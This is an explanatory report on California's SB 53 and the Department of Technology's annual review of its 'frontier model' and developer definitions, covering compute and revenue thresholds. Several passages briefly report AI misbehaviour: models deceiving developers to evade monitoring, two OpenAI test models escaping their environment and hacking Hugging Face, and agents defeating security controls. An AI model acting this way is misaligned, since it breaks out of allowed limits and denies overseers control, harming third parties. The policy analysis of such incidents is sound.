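# The California Department of Technology's Annual Review of Frontier AI Definitions under SB 53

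## What does SB 53 ask the Department of Technology to do?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, or the Act) requires developers of the most heavily trained AI models to disclose how they manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Act applies only to companies that meet its definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", both of which depend on its definition of "frontier model". Because AI changes quickly, the Act requires the California Department of Technology (the Department), the state's information technology agency, to report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether and how to update the three definitions.

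California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the Department to assess recent evidence and developments that bear on the Act's purposes. The Department must then recommend whether and how to change the definitions so that they match the technology, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and submit those recommendations to the Legislature in a report. The word "whether" allows the Department to recommend no change.

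Section 22757.14 also describes what each definition should cover. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers of such models who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers that are "well-resourced". The current definitions approximate these descriptions with numerical thresholds. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. In its annual review, the Department checks whether these thresholds still identify the models and companies the Legislature intended to cover. It must weigh five considerations, including how easily an outsider could verify that a company is covered.

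A fixed compute threshold can become too broad or too narrow over time. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), pointed out that more models could cross the threshold as computing improves and investment continues, which would bring in developers well behind the leaders. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), warned that as training methods become more efficient, a developer may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

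### What the Act is for

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut down a dangerous model, and outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts to propose something better grounded in evidence. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 put some of its recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "very light-touch". The Act requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it sets no particular safety standard.

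*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. According to the report, the Act eases this dilemma by leaving companies to design their own risk practices, making them disclose the evidence, and letting government bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. However, the report counts the question of which companies such a law should cover among the design choices that California faces early in implementation.

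In SB 53's findings, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature noted that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It therefore wanted a law that would track the frontier and warn of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

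That concession makes the Department's task slightly awkward, because it must keep the definitions on the frontier, and a model can be dangerous without being near the frontier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the mandate fairly broadly and expected that the Department could recommend criteria based on what a model can do as well as on compute or revenue. Under section 22757.14, even a definition based on capabilities would have to target models and developers at the frontier.

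### Foundation models and training compute

An AI model of this kind consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program sets these numbers by running data through the model, measuring how far the outputs fall short of what the developer wants, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Each arithmetic operation, usually a multiplication or addition, is a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation" (floating point is the usual way for a computer to store numbers with a fractional part). The total number of operations in training is the model's training compute. The Act also counts operations on whole numbers, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

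The Act's threshold of 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is a total number of operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,170 years, to reach it. Ten thousand such chips working together without interruption would need about 116 days. Faster chips would take less time, but the total would be the same. One passage in the committee's analysis describes the same figure in SB 1047 as operations "per second", which would make it a measure of speed.

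Lawmakers chose compute because it has tracked capability reasonably well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed most progress in AI to scaling, or using ever more resources in training, and inferred that the frontier models at any time are generally those trained with the most compute. The Department has to ask each year whether this empirical generalization still holds.

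To fall under the Act, a model must be a foundation model as well as meet the compute threshold. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The systems behind general chatbots meet all three tests. A system that recommends television shows, an example the committee used for a different purpose, would presumably fail all three however much compute its developer used, because it learns from the viewing habits of one company's customers and does one job.

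### What depends on the definitions

The Act's duties center on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

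Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliating against safety staff who report certain dangers.

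Large frontier developers must do all of this and also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. They must review the framework at least once a year, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Because some risks arise when a company uses a model internally before release, large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use. They must do this every three months by default, though a company may set another reasonable schedule.

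The definition of "large frontier developer" also determines who can be fined. In the text that AGORA reprints, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report or report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section. If the Legislature moved the revenue threshold, it would change which companies face fines as well as how much paperwork they must complete. An amendment would also affect the whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, which take their definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" from the Act's main chapter.

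A company that has never trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold has none of these duties, which is why people argue about where to set the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a think-tank commentary, warns that too broad a definition would subject relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. If the definition is too narrow, a company could release a model as capable as any on the market and publish nothing about its risks.

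### What lies outside the review

Section 22757.14 asks the Department to review only three definitions. "Foundation model" is not among them, although the definition of "frontier model" builds on it. A powerful model trained only on biological data might not count as a foundation model, because that definition requires a broad data set, and no change to the compute threshold would then make it a frontier model. The Department is also not asked to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", including its figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

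The third omission, "critical safety incident", became a policy issue in 2026. Under the Act, loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition may well exclude a model that breaks out of a test environment and hurts nobody. After reports of AI agents defeating security controls and hacking other companies, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. It gave the Government Operations Agency, the Department's parent agency, until November 16 to advise him on possible amendments to the state's AI safety laws, including a wider definition of critical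 safety incidents.

That agency's report is separate from the Department's review and does not fulfill the Department's duty under section 22757.14. On November 18 the Governor announced the agency's recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for baseline safety standards set by the state, independent testing, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The executive order had asked for advice on placing independent auditors inside the labs of "all large frontier developers" and on a "kill switch" for frontier models. If the Legislature enacted rules in those terms, the definitions the Department reviews would carry much heavier obligations than they do now.

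The Department only advises on the definitions, because changing them requires a bill. It has no part in enforcing the Act. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews the incident reports. The Department also does not decide whether a particular company is covered. The Act has no procedure for designating or registering developers, so a company must apply the definitions to itself, and a court would settle a dispute if the Attorney General sued.

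### Where the first review stands

The first report was not yet due in early December 2026. To prepare it, the California Department of Technology opened an online form with a section for each of the three definitions and another for optional input. Anyone interested could respond, for themselves or for an organization, and the Department planned information sessions on how to respond. It said it would review only responses submitted through the form before June 1, 2026, and it reserved the right to publish them with the respondents' names.

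The cut-off fell more than three months before the executive order, so the submissions cannot reflect the order or the agency report that followed. The Department can still consider both, because it must assess "recent evidence and developments" and stakeholder input is only one of the considerations it must weigh.

The state keeps a public list of the reports its agencies owe the Legislature. The entry for this review, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026, and there was still no public sign of a finished report by early December. The Department could have submitted one without announcing it, but there is no particular reason to think so with the deadline still weeks away. The entry lists a due date every January 1 from 2027 to 2039 and gives the end date as "N/A".

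## Who is covered by the three definitions today?

A company can check whether the Act covers it by applying the three definitions in order, because each builds on the one before. The first defines a frontier model using a threshold of 10^26 operations. In the text that AGORA reprints, this count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model.

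A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on that model to meet the frontier-model definition. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The definitions do not depend on where a developer is based or what its model can do. Lawmakers narrowed them before the bill passed. Amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis.

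### Estimating a model's training compute

The Act does not say how to count operations. The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these models the estimate counts only the "active" parameters.

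Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, so the Act barely covers it. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic and can easily be wrong by more than 2%, so a developer this close to the threshold would need records from the training run itself. Even those might not settle the matter, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory and the Act does not specify whether to count the repeats.

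Most models are much further from the threshold. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take around 417 trillion tokens, nearly 14 times as many.

### Later training by the same developer

A base model below the threshold can cross it with further training. Training a base model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. Its developer might then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If this takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model about halfway through the reinforcement learning.

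The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model uses a lot of compute generating attempts, some of which may never be used to adjust its parameters. The Act counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to include the attempts. Compute also carries over from one version of a model to the next, so a developer that keeps training the same model could cross the threshold with a fairly small update.

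Adding the two figures together is straightforward in this example because the developer did all the training itself, but it becomes difficult when two companies are involved.

### When a company becomes a frontier developer

Because the definition uses the words "initiated" and "intends," a company that sets out to train the 1.02 × 10^26 model is a frontier developer from the first day of the run. A company that planned only the 9 × 10^25 base model and decided on the reinforcement learning afterward presumably becomes one when it begins that second stage.

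The Act can be read two ways if a company abandons the larger run after 3 × 10^25 operations. On one reading, the company is a frontier developer because it began training and intended to use enough compute. On the other, it never began training a "frontier model", because the Act defines that as a model that "was trained" above the threshold and no such model ever existed. The first reading is better, because the second would make the phrase "initiated the training of" almost redundant.

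In practice, the abandoned run would probably impose few duties on the company. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and incident reports and a large developer's framework both concern the developer's frontier models. Under the Act, sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company in the middle of its first big training run could therefore be a frontier developer with no frontier model to report on.

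The treatment of unfinished models became contentious in 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment in late July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, which OpenAI revealed voluntarily. In August the company asked California to extend the Act to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The definition of "frontier developer" already covers companies whose models are unfinished, so changing it would not have achieved this. The gap was mainly in the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

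### Revenue, affiliates and the laboratory with little to sell

The revenue test uses gross revenue, so a company that loses money can still be large. It counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI or from California. Because the test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing company does not become large until the year after its revenue passes the threshold. A frontier developer with gross revenue of $200 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 becomes large on January 1, 2027, quite possibly before it has closed its 2026 accounts.

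Affiliates are persons "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. They include parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue is a large frontier developer if its parent earns $10 billion.

Whether investors count as affiliates is less clear. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* says "affiliates" could include major investors. A large shareholding alone shouldn't be enough, because the test is control. But the Act doesn't define control, and an investor with a minority of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board might well have it. If so, the investor's revenue counts, along with that of every other company it controls.

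This matters most for a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. Such a laboratory might have raised $3 billion from investors, none of whom controls it, and trained a model above the threshold, but had only $20 million in revenue last year. It would be a frontier developer but, on the ordinary reading, not a large one, because money from selling shares is capital, not revenue. It would therefore have only the lighter duties and would not be subject to the civil penalty.

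One could argue from the Act's purpose that the laboratory should be covered. The review provision describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced", and a company that can spend billions of dollars surely is. But that phrase is a goal for the Department's review, while the definition itself sets a revenue threshold, and a court would be reluctant to fine a company that fell below it. The bill's history supports either reading. A July 2025 analysis from the California Assembly explained the revenue test as a way to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and our imaginary laboratory has the revenue of a startup but is not small in other respects. For now it would keep the lighter duties, unless there was some question about its accounts, such as whether a partner's advance payment for future services counted as revenue.

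### Fine-tuning another company's model

Many companies build products on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025), a commentary for Lawfare, gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba had used more than 10^26 operations to train a Qwen model, and Airbnb fine-tuned that model for customer service, Airbnb might technically be a frontier developer. Its revenue would make it a large frontier developer, even though it rents out homes and has no part in advancing AI.

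This follows if a company that modifies a model must count all the compute already used to develop it. The Act gives some support for this cumulative reading. It includes the original training run in the total without specifying who must have carried it out, and a "preceding foundation model" could easily be someone else's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative, covering initial training and later modifications, without specifying who performs them. Curl thinks the statute probably supports this reading.

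The alternative is to count only the compute that the company itself used. The clause that best supports this reading, which Curl does not discuss, is the second condition in the definition of "frontier developer". It requires that "the person" has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Airbnb would have used a tiny fraction of that amount. The clause refers back to the definition of "frontier model", so a lawyer could argue that the cumulative count applies here too. But then the clause would add almost nothing to the requirement that the person has trained a frontier model.

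The own-compute reading therefore seems stronger, and it fits what supporters told legislators. A California Legislature floor analysis quotes a statement that the bill applies only to AI companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that adapts a free model for customer service has not done such training.

The vetoed SB 1047 was clearer about fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly's summary of that bill, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Airbnb's project would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so the dispute depends on its general wording.

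The cumulative reading could impose the Act's heaviest duties on hotel chains and banks, but the own-compute reading could exempt companies whose business is AI. Curl worries that application developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with limited oversight.

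The own-compute reading can also leave a model with no responsible developer. Suppose one company publishes the base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds the 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, as in the earlier example, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a transparency report or tell the state about an incident. On the cumulative reading, the second company would have to do both.

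The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advised companies that train or "substantially modify" large-scale models to treat the Act as a near-term priority. That is sensible advice for a client, but some of these companies may not meet the definitions.

A related dispute is whether the original developer of a frontier model must report on changes other people make to it. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and the commentary *More on SB 53* asks who must have done the modifying. Even if it could be anyone, the duty arises from deploying the modified version, so an original developer that had nothing to do with the release should have nothing to publish. The fear that it might have to report on changes made by strangers, who may be anonymous if the model is open-weight, therefore looks overstated.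 Whether the stranger must publish a report depends on whether the stranger is a frontier developer, which again depends on whose compute counts.

### When nobody knows the base model's compute

A company that accepts the cumulative reading needs to know how much compute went into the model it downloaded, but often it can't find out. According to Curl, Alibaba did not disclose the compute it used for Qwen, so neither a company building on the model nor a regulator could be sure whether the threshold had been crossed.

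Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can find its number of active parameters and use the formula to estimate how many training tokens it would have taken to reach 10^26 operations. A 40-billion-parameter model would need the implausible 417 trillion tokens calculated above, so a company fine-tuning it can be fairly confident that it is below the threshold. A model with one trillion active parameters would need 16.7 trillion tokens, which is plausible, so the company can only guess without the developer's figures. The estimate also misses much of the compute used for any reinforcement learning.

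The definitions do not require that a person know the model's compute, so on a strict reading the company is a frontier developer if the true total is high enough, even if nobody told it the total. The company could argue that it cannot "intend" to use an amount of compute it doesn't know about, but this only helps with future training. Once training is over, the test is whether the person "has used" enough. The problem largely disappears on the own-compute reading, because the company needs only its own records.

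### Distilled models

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can rival the teacher while needing far less compute to train. AI companies guard against this. For example, xAI (2025) described security measures against large-scale distillation of its models' reasoning in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and called such distillation highly effective for quickly reproducing advanced capabilities.

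A student model can fall far below the threshold. Suppose the teacher is the model from the first example, with one trillion active parameters and 1.02 × 10^26 operations of training, and it generates one trillion tokens of training text for the student. Generating text takes only the two forward operations per parameter for each token, or about 2 × 10^24 operations in total. Training a 40-billion-parameter student on that text takes another 2.4 × 10^23. Even if both figures count, the student reaches little more than 2% of the threshold.

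The student becomes a frontier model only if the teacher's training also counts, and the text gives little reason to think it does. The student is a separate model with its own parameters and its own original training run, which doesn't include the teacher's training. Distillation also isn't ordinarily a modification of the teacher, because it leaves the teacher unchanged. The argument for counting the teacher's training is that the student would be far less capable without it, but this is more a reason to change the definition, as Curl suggests the Department may need to do, than an interpretation of the current one.

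The duties also depend on who distills the model. A developer that distills its own model is already a frontier developer and keeps its duties for the teacher, including, if it is a large developer, the duty to assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But it could release the student without a transparency report unless a court held that the student was a "substantially modified version" of the teacher. An unrelated company that pays for access to the teacher and trains a student on its answers has no duties under the Act.

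### Which companies treat themselves as covered

There is no official list of covered companies, so the best evidence comes from their own statements. Anthropic endorsed the bill and, on December 19, 2025, published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which serves as its compliance document for the Act. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan.

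xAI followed with a framework dated December 30, two days before the Act took effect, which it said complied with the Act. It borrowed the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. A later version from xAI (2026), effective June 30, 2026, takes much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including the California Act. This wording is slightly less direct than saying the Act applies to OpenAI, but a company would have little reason to write such a document about a law it thought irrelevant. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's gives a figure for training compute, so an outsider can't tell from them which models crossed the threshold, or by how much.

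The evidence is weaker for other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and the three companies above had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver. But a published policy does not show that a company has trained a model above 10^26 operations or believes the Act covers it, because companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, two years before SB 53 became law.

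Outside analysts disagree about whether any model had crossed the threshold when the Act was new. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no foundation model at the time met the threshold, which was several orders of magnitude above that generation of models, yet it also puts the number of covered companies at five to eight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside estimates put a few models above the threshold, including ones from OpenAI and xAI.

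Carnegie's account is much more plausible. If the threshold were several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above existing models, the largest of them would have used 10^24 operations or fewer. The 40-billion-parameter model in the example above, which is modest by current standards, takes seven times that. Brookings' two statements are also hard to reconcile. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun training a frontier model, so both statements could be true only if five to eight companies were all attempting an enormous jump in compute at the same time.

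## What must the Department take into account?

Section 22757.14 sets a target for each definition, a short description of the models or companies it should cover. It also lists five considerations for choosing a definition that meets the target: comparable federal and international thresholds, stakeholder input, how early a company can tell whether the Act covers it, how easily the company can determine this, and whether an outsider can check the answer. The Legislature did not rank these considerations, and a change that does well on one can do badly on another.

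### The three targets

"Frontier model" should apply to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The Act does not define the frontier, and its threshold of 10^26 operations is only a stand-in. People who define it tend to compare models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines the frontier as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on either ordinary tests or assessments of high-risk capabilities, every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

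Under both definitions, the set of frontier models changes as the field advances. A model that leads one year can drop out the next because other models have improved. Under the Act's fixed threshold, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations remains a frontier model however much other models improve. Even if the 10^26 threshold had identified the frontier perfectly when the Act passed, it would gradually cover more models that had fallen behind.

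"Frontier developer" should cover developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier", so the company must be at the frontier as well as its model. Suppose a company trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, then stopped training models and began selling software built on other companies' models. It would still be a frontier developer under the current definition, which covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, but it would hardly be at the frontier. This requirement would also give the Department a reason to exclude Airbnb if fine-tuning a large open-weight model had brought it under the Act.

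"Large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" frontier developers. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to considering size. In a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September 2025, they argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They pointed out that small companies can build risky models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

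The letter cited the experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had advised against generic thresholds based on the developer. Such thresholds could miss important AI companies, some of which have fairly few employees, and catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The Act mostly avoids catching those huge companies, because revenue matters only once a company has met the compute test. It could still miss important AI companies, but the Legislature chose to put the heaviest duties on companies that could afford them. The Department could recommend a better measure of resources, such as money raised or spent on training, but dropping resources altogether would abandon the Legislature's aim.

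The targets leave out smaller developers and those behind the frontier, though the Legislature conceded that their models may one day be dangerous too. An earlier version of the bill addressed this. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July 2025, the Attorney General would have updated the definition of a covered developer by regulation. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal, because it could not have added them to the definition itself.

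The enacted review provision imposes no such duty. Suppose the Department learned that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, far behind the leaders, could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The Department could not easily justify calling the model "frontier". It could still describe the danger in its report, since it must assess evidence relevant to the Act's purposes, and it could suggest separate legislation.

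### How much the Department may propose

The Department reviews each of these definitions as a whole, so it can recommend replacing compute with another measure as well as changing the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the mandate the same way, partly because compute alone might not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk.

A committee analysis isn't law, but this reading fits the text. The Department must recommend "whether and how" to update the definitions, and nothing in section 22757.14 limits those recommendations to changing numbers. The reading is also consistent with the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted policymakers to be able to change the metrics as well as adjust their values.

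Lawmakers often worry that an agency with this much freedom will extend a law beyond its original subject. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early draft of the California Report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) gave the example of a law about extreme risks that ends up regulating mundane chatbots. They suggested a purpose clause, which states a law's intended scope and so limits later updates. The Act's three targets limit updates in much the same way. A recommendation to cover every customer-service chatbot would not fit any of the targets, even if the Department had strong evidence that such chatbots cause problems.

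### Federal and international thresholds

The first consideration contains a weak duty and a strong one. The Department must "take into account" similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. It can meet this duty by seriously considering a threshold, even if it then rejects it. But where a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the Department "shall align" its recommendations with that definition "to the extent" that doing so fits the Act's purposes.

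Suppose an international standards body adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations for managing catastrophic risk. The Department would have to consider that figure, but could explain why it preferred 10^26. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic AI risk with a threshold of 3 × 10^26, the Department would have to recommend that threshold even if it thought the existing one was better, unless the exception applied. If a federal agency suggested the same figure in guidance, the Department would only have to consider it.

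The exception depends on the Act's purposes. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these are to warn of serious risks at the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. A federal definition could conflict with these purposes if its threshold were so high that no model reached it, because the public would receive no warnings. It could also conflict if the threshold were low enough to cover hundreds of startups, because it would impose the burden the Legislature wanted to avoid. A moderately different threshold would be harder to reject, because the purposes don't require 10^26 specifically.

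The words "to the extent" also seem to allow partial alignment. If a federal law had a clear method for counting compute but applied only to models sold to the federal government, the Department could adopt the method and leave out the restriction.

The statute is less clear on how the Department should treat a federal definition written for another purpose, such as export control. The consideration opens with thresholds "for the management of catastrophic risk", which suggests that only definitions for that purpose count, but the alignment clause does not repeat the phrase. The narrower reading seems better, because a definition designed to keep chips or models away from a foreign military might have little to do with which companies should publish safety information.

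The alignment duty was a late addition. The July version of the bill already had the five considerations, but it required the Attorney General only to take federal thresholds into account. The stronger duty has no effect until a federal law or regulation contains a suitable definition. The Center for Data Innovation describes a bipartisan House draft that would create one if enacted.

### Early, simple and checkable definitions

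The last three considerations closely follow the California Report. Bommasani and colleagues compared thresholds by "determination time" (when someone can first measure the relevant quantity), "measurability" (how hard it is to measure and how far people agree on the method), and "external verifiability" (whether anyone outside the company can measure it). They published the report on June 17, 2025, and the July 8 version of SB 53 contained a counterpart to each criterion.

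The report also sorted thresholds into four types, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its score on a hacking test), or the model's impact (such as its number of users). All four have precedents elsewhere. For example, American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, a threshold based on the product itself, and the European Union applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, a threshold based on impact. The report advised choosing, by default, the type that best matches the law's aim and then considering the practical problems.

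The Department must consider how well a person can tell, "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, whether they will be a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. Training compute meets this criterion well because companies budget for it in advance. A company can tell beforehand that a run of 3 × 10^25 operations will stay well below the threshold, and that it should prepare to report incidents if it plans a run of 3 × 10^26.

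Revenue is harder to know in advance. A company that starts training in October and plans a release in March may not know in October whether its revenue for the year will exceed $500 million, and therefore whether its transparency report will have to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The Department might reduce this uncertainty by recommending that the test use revenue from an earlier year, but a fast-growing company would escape the heavier duties for longer.

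The Department must consider simplicity, meaning how complex it is to determine whether the Act covers a person or model. This goes a little further than measurability, because a quantity can be easy to measure while the rule for using it is hard to apply. For example, a company may have perfect records of its own computing and still not know whether to count the operations another company used to train the base model.

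A change that makes a definition more accurate can also make it more complicated. Curl proposed counting all the compute behind a model, whoever performed it, but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb and include Google, which fits the aim of covering developers "themselves at the frontier" quite well. But someone would have to decide whether a carmaker with 300 AI researchers has a substantial AI business, and whether the answer changes if most of them work on self-driving cars. Curl acknowledged that the approach would have its own ambiguities.

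External verifiability matters because companies currently decide for themselves whether the Act covers them. Bommasani and colleagues warned that earlier AI policy in New York, which also relied on companies' own judgments, had met with widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt or breaking the law. California could have the same problem. Suppose a company releases a strong model without a transparency report and keeps its training compute secret. The company may not have been required to publish anything if it used 9 × 10^25 operations, but it has broken the law if it used 2 × 10^26, and the model would look much the same to a user in either case.

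The aim is a definition that "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify, but those parties differ in what they can check. A company that rents out computing can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it may be able to estimate the customer's training compute, while a university researcher usually can't. If the developer owns its data centers, there may be no independent operator to ask. Bommasani and colleagues listed possible verification by data-center operators as an advantage of compute thresholds, but noted elsewhere that it may require monitoring the hardware. The Department will have to decide whether verification by one well-placed party is enough or whether the public should be able to check too.

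### Where the considerations conflict

Suppose the Act covered any foundation model that could find and exploit serious flaws in at least 40 of 100 widely used programs without human help. This test would track the danger of cyberattacks much more directly than training compute does. It could also cover a distilled model with frontier abilities but little training compute of its own. An outsider with access to the model could rerun the test without the developer's records.

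However, the developer could not know the result until the model existed. It could forecast the result before training, but the forecast might be wrong, and capabilities sometimes improve late in training. The test would also be more complicated than a compute threshold. A model might pass with good software tools and 50 attempts at each program but fail without either, so the law or an official would have to specify the test conditions. Bommasani and colleagues found thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but thought it was unsettled which evaluations were trustworthy enough to use.

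A late answer matters more for some duties than for others. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a model, so it could test the finished model and still have time to write the report. A late answer is a bigger problem for a rule about protecting unreleased weights, because a thief could take the weights before the developer had run the test. Bommasani and colleagues made the same general point about rules on training data, which a developer can't easily follow if it has already used the data when it learns that the rules apply.

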